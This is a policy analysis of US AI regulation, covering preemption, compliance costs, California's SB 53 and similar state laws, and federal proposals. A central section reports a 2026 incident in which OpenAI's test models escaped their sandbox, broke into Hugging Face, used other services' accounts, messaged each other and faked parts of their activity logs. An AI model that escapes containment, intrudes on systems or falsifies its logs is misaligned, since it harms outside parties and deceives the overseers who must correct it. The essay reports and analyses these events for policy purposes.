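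Lawmakers can fix these drafting problems without limiting a law to catastrophes. California's frontier AI statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines an AI model in almost the same words that Stout criticizes. It doesn't burden people who use spreadsheets, because its duties apply only to developers of models trained with enormous computing power. A law on hiring could be just as precise if it covered only software that ranks or rejects applicants. The American Action Forum's *Regulatory Approaches to AI* favours a "light-touch, risk-based framework" with stronger safeguards where the potential for harm is high, and its examples of high-risk systems are those used in hiring, lending and criminal justice. The 2023 Senate bill takes a similar approach.

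Stout would leave such uses to the regulators who already know them, with financial agencies handling automated lending and health authorities handling diagnostic software. That makes sense for products that fit within one industry, but it is less helpful for a general-purpose chatbot that both gives medical advice and discusses suicide with teenagers.

### What compliance costs

Legal review, documentation and audits cost roughly the same whether a company has ten customers or ten million. A compliance programme that cost $2 million a year would take 20% of a firm's revenue if that revenue were $10 million, but 0.02% if it were $10 billion. The smaller firm might leave the market, and the larger one would then face less competition. Thierer and Stout both worry especially about open-source developers, who often give their models away.

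The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence of how large the cost would be. ICLE relies on a 2022 estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, that differing state privacy laws would cost firms operating in several states more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. ICLE says firms must maintain separate compliance systems because states define terms such as "consent" differently, but it does not explain how ITIF calculated the cost or say who funded the estimate.

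The estimate is of limited use here. It is a ten-year forecast published in 2022, not a record of what companies spent. It concerns privacy laws, which affect almost any business with customer data, whereas the FRONTIER Act would apply to a small number of AI developers. It also measures the cost of laws that differ from one another, so a single federal law that replaced them might save money even if it covered many subjects.

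There seems to be no comparable estimate for a law on frontier AI, but there is some indirect evidence. When Anthropic published its plan for complying with California's frontier law, it described the required practices as ones that responsible laboratories already follow voluntarily. If so, a narrow reporting law should add little to their costs. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, since a rival that hadn't adopted the practices would have to spend more to comply. Its remark also concerned publishing documents, and continuing assessment by an IVO would probably cost much more. Nobody has yet licensed an IVO or set a price for its assessments.

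Congress can protect small developers by exempting them. The FRONTIER Act does this with spending and revenue thresholds, and a law with stricter duties could do the same. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover developers that spend heavily on research but sell very little.

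Exemptions work less well for laws about how people use AI. Many employers, landlords and clinics are small, so a law on automated decisions must either exempt them and miss some of the harm or impose the fixed costs that worry Thierer. This is a better argument against regulating small users than against adding duties for large developers.

### Is existing law enough?

Light-touch advocates don't usually deny that AI causes ordinary harms, but they think laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products already deal with most of them. ICLE gives several examples. The FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it could do a lawyer's work. In 2023 the federal employment discrimination agency announced a $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup, which it had accused of using recruiting software that automatically rejected older applicants. ICLE concludes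 that civil rights law has no gap for a new statute to fill.

The cases show that using a computer doesn't exempt a company from the law. They are less informative about the developers of general-purpose models, because DoNotPay made false claims about its own product and iTutorGroup was accused of programming its own software to discriminate. Neither case tested whether a developer is responsible when somebody else uses its model to do harm, which courts are still working out. The American Action Forum also concedes that under a light-touch approach, AI could cause discrimination, deepfakes and privacy violations before safeguards are in place.

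Some people who argue that existing law is enough also want Congress to cut it back. This is inconsistent, because if existing law is enough, Congress should leave it alone.

ICLE wants states to keep enforcing their general consumer, civil rights and tort laws. It also wants Congress to preempt state laws related to the design, development, training or validation of AI systems, using the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 as a model. That act bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that this wording blocked passengers' claims under Illinois's general consumer fraud statute. In *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014), it held that the wording could also block claims based on court-made rules. Similar wording for AI could therefore defeat claims that a developer designed or tested its model carelessly, including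 many product liability claims, unless a savings clause protected them.

Some of ICLE's other requests would loosen federal protections. Under current law, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, even if it used a complicated algorithm. ICLE would let the lender meet this duty with an explanation that satisfies documentation and testing standards, even if nobody can fully interpret the model. It also wants agencies to offer safe harbours to firms that follow approved practices. These reforms might be sensible, but they could leave an applicant with less protection than the existing law that ICLE considers sufficient.

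The White House's proposal has a similar problem. It would let states enforce general laws against developers, but not "penalize" them for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Suppose a developer ignores repeated warnings that its model is helping criminals attack hospitals, and one attack shuts down an emergency ward. State law can sometimes hold a careless company responsible for a crime it should have foreseen. The proposal might prevent that if "penalize" covers damages awarded by state courts as well as fines. Many of the feared catastrophes would result from deliberate misuse, so the White House would limit what states can do about them without proposing a federal duty on developers as a replacement.

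One can hold the view consistently. Thierer's moratorium would block new AI-specific rules but leave older laws and court-made remedies in force. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) accepts preemption on a few subjects, such as catastrophic-risk testing, in return for a strong federal law, but rejects any immunity or safe harbour for companies that comply. It is harder to tell whether the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* is consistent. It expects general state laws to remain untouched "or exist with light guardrails", and it criticises a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, for inviting a wave of lawsuits through open-ended liability. But leaving existing law alone means accepting some lawsuits, including ones whose outcome developers can't predict.

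### Why catastrophes might need a federal duty

The argument for singling out catastrophic risk is that other institutions handle it unusually badly. Markets do little about it because most of the people at risk aren't customers. A buyer may pay more for an accurate model, but has little reason to pay more for one that is less useful to terrorists. The threat of damages also has a limited effect, because a company with $50 billion in assets can't pay for $1 trillion in harm.

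States have a different weakness because AI models cross state lines. A model released in California is available in Ohio the same day, so a state that hosts AI companies gets much of the benefit and only a small share of the risk. The White House calls AI development "inherently interstate" and stresses its importance for foreign policy and national security. Federal agencies also have classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that a state regulator would probably lack. In the announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Trahan presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to protect people from catastrophic risks without slowing innovation.

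California, New York and Illinois nevertheless passed frontier AI laws before Congress did, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely matched theirs. Congress would be taking over an approach that states had already worked out. Supporters of a federal law can still reply that requiring a report is easier than judging it, and that the federal government is better placed to judge whether a model makes a biological weapon easier to build.

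However, relying mainly on disclosure is odd if markets and states handle these dangers so badly. Amodei's comparison with aircraft matters because aircraft makers must do more than describe their safety plans. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar imbalance in one frontier developer's policy blueprint, which described preemption in far more detail than liability for severe harm. Liability was supposed to give the other duties force, but the blueprint mentioned it only as a single principle.

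The FRONTIER Act partly meets this objection through IVOs and emergency orders. Anthropic's leaked draft would not go as far. According to Hashim, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so a meaningful legal standard should apply, though not one so high that the government could never use the power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied that some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, and that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards.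 Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Some critics accept the focus on catastrophes but object to how much state law Congress would preempt in exchange. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But in a report carried by ArcaMax, he said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that state laws already do far more for child safety and consumers.

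### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds for casualties and property damage match those in California's law. Anthropic's draft used the same figures and would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk on that scale, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Cimino said Anthropic had taken the threshold directly from California, that it didn't absolve companies of liability, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it. He gave no reason for choosing 50 casualties over 10 or 500. Mowshowitz describes the thresholds as a compromise between worried people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher. He thinks complaints that they are too high are valid.

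A model with a real and foreseeable chance of helping someone kill 1,000 people would meet the definition even if nobody ever tried. But the definition leaves out some serious harms. A cyberattack that could kill 40 people and destroy $900 million of hospital equipment falls below both limits, and the bill doesn't combine deaths and damage. A government or company might use a model to identify dissidents or manipulate an election without killing anyone or damaging property. An attack that closed a payment network for a day might cost businesses billions in sales, but it is unclear whether lost sales count as lost property.

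The biggest gap concerns harm that happens to one person at a time, which can add up to more than one large harm. If a chatbot had 500 million users and contributed to one extra death a year for every million of them, it would contribute to 500 deaths a year, each in a separate incident. If a model created a 1% chance each year of an attack that killed 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. The FRONTIER Act would cover the risk of the attack but not the chatbot's harm, even though the chatbot's expected toll is five times as high.

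If the attack could kill a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, far more than the chatbot's. Researchers can count deaths linked to chatbots, at least in principle, but they can't use past data to estimate the probability of an attack unlike any that has happened. Disagreements about the threshold are often disagreements about that probability.

A defender of the threshold might say that federal duties should go where other laws do least, rather than where total harm is greatest. The family of someone who died after using a chatbot can identify the company and sue it, and the company can probably afford to pay. This is reasonable, but only if courts accept such claims and Congress doesn't preempt them. The argument is also weaker for small losses spread across many people. If a misleading AI product costs 10 million people $20 each, the total is $200 million, but hardly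 anyone will hire a lawyer over $20.

Lowering the threshold would also have drawbacks. If it were five injuries, developers might have to assess every way a model could contribute to a car crash or a medication error, and the reports on dangerous weapons might get lost among the others. But Congress doesn't have to use the same threshold for every duty. Writing a risk assessment costs far less than taking a popular model off the market, so it makes sense to require an assessment for dangers too small to justify a suspension. The FRONTIER Act already does something similar for incident reports by requiring developers to report stolen model weights however little harm results. Congress could also lower the threshold for published safety frameworks without making it easier for the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model.

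## What have incident reports and published safety plans achieved so far?

Three states have enacted laws much like the disclosure parts of the FRONTIER Act, so Congress has some evidence of how such duties work in practice. California, New York and Illinois all require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. But only California's law was in force during 2026, so the record covers eleven months in one state. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that the law did not require a report.

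### Three laws, one of them in force

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
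| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three laws lets an injured person sue for a violation. In California, only the attorney general can bring an enforcement action (McGuireWoods, 2025). Illinois legislators amended their bill to say that it gives private citizens no way to sue, according to the Daily Herald. The main novelty in Illinois is the yearly audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as a significant step beyond the other two laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes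 Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls the three statutes an effective national standard, since Congress seems unlikely to act soon.

California's SB 53 sets an undemanding standard. According to an official analysis for the California Assembly, it prescribes no particular safety practices but requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. An incident report can be very short. Under the text reproduced by CounselStack, the developer must explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement", and indicate whether it involved internal use of a model.

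### California's first year

Large developers have published frameworks, but many had done so before SB 53 required it. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page where California's emergency services office (Cal OES) collects reports, describes publication as an existing industry practice that some companies followed inconsistently. The law mainly made the frameworks enforceable, so a developer that breaks its own framework now risks a penalty.

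An early dispute showed how hard it can be to prove a breach. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI disputed this, and the group replied that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law, but California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 since then. Because companies write the frameworks the state holds them to, vague wording protects them, and the law gives them little reason to be precise.

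The number of incident reports is not public. Developers and members of the public submit them confidentially, and the state's reporting page gives no counts. The emergency services office's first summary to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The CalMatters reporter Khari Johnson (2025) pointed out that the public will not learn which models were involved, because the summary will be anonymized. For example, a hospital choosing between two AI suppliers could not use it to find out which had lost control of a model.

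Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, had already warned that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

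Supporters can reply that SB 53 was meant as a start. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that can inform later laws. That is a reasonable goal for a first statute, and a fair test of it is whether California learned about the events of summer 2026 because of SB 53.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had meant to keep them off the internet, but without human instruction they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to search for the test answers.

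Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of its credentials, according to the statement quoted in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had to replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also advised users to replace their access tokens, which left some of the work to them. Nobody was physically injured. OpenAI (2026) added in an update on 28 July that the models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident. Most of the damage and cleanup work fell on outsiders who had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

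The dates in this table come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models using the internet without permission and leaving messages for each other |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an internal outage, then resumes testing once it has made repairs |
| From 10 July | The models break into Hugging Face over several days |
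| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a security alert and connects its models to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two research groups publish a separate one |

OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the alarm. But the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The difference matters because reporting deadlines usually run from when a company discovers an incident. On either account, Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first and disclosed it publicly five days before OpenAI did.

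OpenAI decided how much to reveal. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), published eight days after OpenAI's first announcement, contrasted the victim's detailed account with the short list from OpenAI, whose models had done the damage. OpenAI published a much fuller report in August, in which it admitted that the staff handling the July outage had not understood the earlier warning signs. The company also let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study the models' behaviour. But Mission Local found that they could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. They could therefore explain a good deal about what the models did, but not why OpenAI had failed to act on what its staff saw in May.

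### Did any law require a report?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the three state laws define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories apply only if someone has suffered harm, ranging from bodily injury to catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face did not come close to causing such harm.

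The fourth category, a model deceiving its developer, closely matches the one in the FRONTIER Act. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models had arguably used deception, and arguably done so outside a test designed to elicit it. They doubted that the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, because it was so far from mass injury.

State officials were more certain. Jonathan Snow of the emergency services office told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reached the same conclusion, partly because it read the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is too broad, because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI was testing the ability to hack.

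Snow was also speaking on 10 August, two weeks before the detailed reports came out. METR then reported that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much more like deceiving a developer than anything known in July. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" showing that capable models could take dangerous actions no human had directed. A lawyer could now make a credible argument that SB 53 did require a report. But a company would not have had that evidence within the 15 days it had to decide whether to file, and a rule that takes a month of forensic work to apply is a poor way to alert a government.

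European law is less clear. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by results such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face attack does not fit that definition well. OpenAI has also signed the code of practice that accompanies the Act, which is broader and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. But OpenAI could argue that the duty did not cover the model mainly responsible, since it was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release.

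The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, because OpenAI would struggle to deny losing control of models that had spent days inside another company's servers. If the 72-hour reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its models, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the company's public announcement, so the government would have gained little time. A report about the events of late May could have made a difference, because it would have arrived more than a month before the attack. But OpenAI would argue that the period had not begun then, because the people in charge had not yet understood what their colleagues had seen.

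### What people did with the information

Disclosure had consequences in 2026, though SB 53's reporting system had little to do with them. After the public announcements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, also noted reports of a widening FTC inquiry. Bonta sued on 16 November.

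The title page of his complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. As part of its case, the state alleges that these assurances were misleading and that the company failed to follow its internal policies. Investigators can use published safety plans in the same way, even when the statute requiring them is weak.

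Private groups used public information too. On 12 November four organisations sued five AI developers under the same unfair competition law, asking for court orders rather than damages. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a list of incidents involving a university library, an Australian health database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It cites newspapers and broadcasters for these incidents. If the companies had reported them only through California's confidential portal, the plaintiffs could not have used them.

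Bonta's investigators found that public information was not enough. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported that the state accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the full range of incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. These are one side's allegations in a pending case, but they suggest that a regulator needs the power to demand records and question staff, since Bonta would have learned less from a short incident report than from OpenAI's blog.

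More detail would also help buyers and insurers. An insurer could charge more to cover a developer with a history of escapes, and a bank could refuse to give that developer's models access to its systems. Both would need to know the developer's name, which California's anonymized summary will leave out.

SB 53, like the FRONTIER Act, provides no payments to victims, so even the most detailed report would not have compensated Hugging Face. Disclosure also does not set a minimum level of safety. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for its July tests to measure the models' full abilities, which SB 53 does not forbid. A developer could describe this practice honestly in its framework, follow the framework exactly, and still run a test that endangers other companies.

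### Evidence from data breaches and drinking water

One year of a single state law cannot show whether mandatory disclosure makes AI safer, but researchers have measured the effects of some older disclosure laws.

Data-breach laws require a company that loses personal information to tell the people affected. States adopted these laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had one with states that did not yet have one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) made this comparison using complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. The effect is modest, and the data are imperfect because many victims never complain to the FTC.

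Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found a larger effect in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008). Federal law began requiring water utilities to give customers a yearly report on contamination and violations, and the larger utilities had to mail it. The study followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Utilities that had to mail the reports cut their total violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. These are big reductions for a duty that mainly involved printing and postage, though some of the improvement might reflect changes in testing, because utilities test their own water.

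In both cases the information went to people who could act on it. Someone who hears about a breach can freeze her credit, and a water customer can complain to local officials. The water utilities also had to meet legal limits on contamination, so customers learned from the reports when those limits had been exceeded. Incident reports under California's SB 53 go confidentially to a state office, and the law sets no safety standard for judging them. The studies are therefore better evidence for public, specific disclosure about named companies than for SB 53.

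### Getting companies to report

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its models more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint. Under SB 53's definition, it may not have had to report any of these events. Even under a broader definition, developers could not report events they failed to notice.

Raw counts can also mislead. Suppose one developer monitors its models closely and reports 80 incidents, while another monitors them badly and reports five. The second company looks safer but may well be more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies which volunteer information also attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. When KQED reported on the attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed any failure to contain a model. A mandatory rule would at least remove some of the advantage of staying quiet.

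Arnold and Llerena would first drop the harm requirement for the most worrying events, such as stolen model weights and loss of control. They would also require reports of events that reveal something unexpected, such as an advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a failure of the developer's security. An agency could revise the list as it learned more and investigate when a report left questions unanswered. To limit the burden, most incidents could wait for a periodic report, and a company in an emergency could send a brief notice first and details later. This trade-off seems sensible. If five developers each had 100 such events a year, the agency would get about ten reports a week, which a small expert staff could read.

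A company required only to pass on its risk assessments may choose to carry out fewer of them. SB 53 creates this incentive because it requires large developers to submit a summary of "any assessment" they have made of the risks from using their models internally. Setting minimum requirements for the assessments would address this, but it would take the law beyond reporting.

Workers could reveal what their employers leave out, but SB 53 gives them limited protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed which workers the law covers. The final version mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a hidden incident might not be protected.

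Crash reporting for self-driving cars shows why outside evidence matters. Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise reported the crash but left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million, and admitted in a separate criminal case that it had filed a false report. Video from the car had recorded what happened, and the woman's injuries needed explaining, but when a model misbehaves inside a developer's own systems, the company may hold the only record.

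In August, OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Illinois's audits might catch some omissions, since an auditor can compare a company's reports with its internal records, but they do not begin until 2028.

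## What would broader federal regulation add?

Under a reporting law, a developer could run a dangerous test without breaking any rule, as long as it described the test accurately. Broader proposals would regulate the conduct itself through four mechanisms: a duty of care that the government enforces, testing before release, a power to block a release, and rules for particular uses such as hiring, credit and children's chatbots. Several proposals combine these mechanisms.

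| Proposal | Main duty | Scope | Enforcement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | The most advanced models | The Commerce Secretary could demand proof, and the government could block a release | Under negotiation, with no public text |
| Cantwell framework | Meet federal standards and pass an independent audit before release | Frontier models, with separate principles for children and consequential decisions | Undecided, possibly civil or criminal penalties | Principles only, from October 2026 |
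| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Test models securely before release | Advanced models | Mandatory testing, voluntary incident reports | Part of a package announced in July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Take part in federal testing before release | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Energy Department testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day | Introduced in September 2025, not law |
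| Algorithmic Accountability Act (Wyden) | Assess and reduce harm from automated decisions | Larger companies whose software helps decide on jobs, credit, housing and similar matters | FTC and state attorneys general | Reintroduced in 2025, not law |

### A duty of care enforced by the government

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has been negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. Rozen reported in September that the draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks (*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Stan reports that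 the bill would cover only the most advanced models, and that the US companies with such models were Google, Anthropic and OpenAI (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would mainly hold a large developer to its own safety plan, while a duty of care would let the government object to the plan itself. Suppose a developer knows that a model might reach the internet through a weak point in its test network, and runs a hacking test anyway. If the developer's plan does not mention network security, it may not have violated the plan. Under a duty of care, the Commerce Department could ask for evidence that the network was secure and treat a poor answer as a violation.

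The difficulty is deciding what is reasonable. A court judging a surgeon can look at what thousands of other surgeons do. If only three companies build the most advanced models, common practice is whatever those three have chosen, and a duty based on it would do little to improve their conduct. Somebody outside the industry has to set a minimum. In an August blueprint, ARI (2026) proposed that developers keep writing their own safety frameworks while the federal government defines what counts as adequate and independent assessors check compliance. Companies would keep some freedom over their methods.

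The Senate duty would require more than a reporting law does, but it would not necessarily cover more harms. If the senators define catastrophic risk as California does, the duty might not cover carelessness that led to another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

The negotiations had stalled by late September. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after it. One dispute was over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, while Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges". The senators do not appear to have published a text since. Cruz will lose the chair when Democrats take control in January. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing,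 Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes their plans for bills on independent testing, consumer protection and companies' responsibility for harm.

### Testing before release

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a more demanding plan on 7 October. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would cover cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control and agents that escape from secure test environments. A developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met the standards.

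Testing would continue after release, and Cantwell would divide the work by subject. According to a committee aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), national security experts might test whether a model can help design a biological weapon, while private testers might check whether AI agents deceive their operators. Developers would also have to disclose risks and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. In its November letter, Senator Hickenlooper's office asked Democrats to consider banning recursive self-improvement altogether.

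Cantwell's plan is a set of principles that may become more than one bill. It does not specify who would choose and pay the auditor, an important gap because release would depend on the auditor's approval. The plan is also a change of approach for Cantwell, who earlier in 2026 co-sponsored a bill directing NIST's AI centre to develop voluntary testing standards.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, run a federal AI evaluation programme. Developers could not deploy a covered model unless they took part and handed over code, training data and model weights on request. As introduced, however, the bill does not expressly require a good result, so a company could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and still release the model. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include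 licensing, so the bill is partly a way of gathering evidence for a stricter law.

After the Hugging Face attack, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced his Secure AI Development Act as part of a package. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill would require secure testing before deployment and create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents. The FRONTIER Act does the reverse, requiring incident reports but letting a company release a model without waiting for outside tests.

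### What happens if the government does nothing?

Proposed pre-release rules differ most in whether a company can release a model before a decision is made. Under Cantwell's plan, a model would stay off the market until an auditor approved it. Under the Senate draft and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, a company could release its model unless the government intervened, and could challenge a blocking decision in court. Anthropic's leaked draft would have required the government to persuade a court before blocking a release.

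The Institute for Security and Technology found a weak version of this mechanism in the developer's blueprint it reviewed. The blueprint would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate each model before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace.

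Suppose an agency can evaluate 30 models a year and companies want to release 50. If companies may release a model whenever the agency misses its review deadline, 20 models a year reach the public unexamined. If release requires approval, 20 models are waiting at the end of the first year, and the last in line will wait another eight months. More funding would ease either problem, but the default determines whether a shortage exposes the public to unexamined models or delays companies' releases.

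A 1938 statute set the weaker default for US drug law, allowing a company to sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Starting in 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Kelsey succeeded under this rule only because she was unusually persistent. In 1962, Congress required companies to get the agency's approval before selling a new drug.

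### Hiring, credit and children's chatbots

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would address harms that the frontier proposals mostly leave out. Democrats have introduced versions since 2019, and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon reintroduced it in 2025. Larger companies would have to assess the effects of automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, medical care or education. They would also have to try to reduce any serious harms they found and send summaries of their assessments to the FTC, which would publish some of the information. Companies that supply the software would have duties too.

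Broader regulation would reveal patterns that individuals cannot see. If a job screening program passes 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 180 of 1,000 female applicants, the women's pass rate is 60% of the men's, well below the 80% threshold that a 1978 federal rule of thumb uses as a warning sign. A rejected woman sees only her own rejection. The employer can compare the rates, but without a duty to check it might never do so, and might prefer not to know.

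The bill relies on companies to assess themselves, and the FTC would struggle to examine thousands of reports closely. A company could also comply with the duty as written by trying to reduce a harm, even if it failed. Supporters of light regulation have a fair point about cost, because the bill would reach many ordinary businesses, though its size thresholds would exempt most small ones.

The GUARD Act, as Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. Designing a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide could bring a criminal fine of up to $100,000. A ban is easier to apply than a duty to act reasonably, since an investigator only has to show that a child got access. But the ban would also deny companions to teenagers who benefit from them, and age checks would require adults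 to give up some privacy. Cantwell's framework also includes protections for children, but in much less detail.

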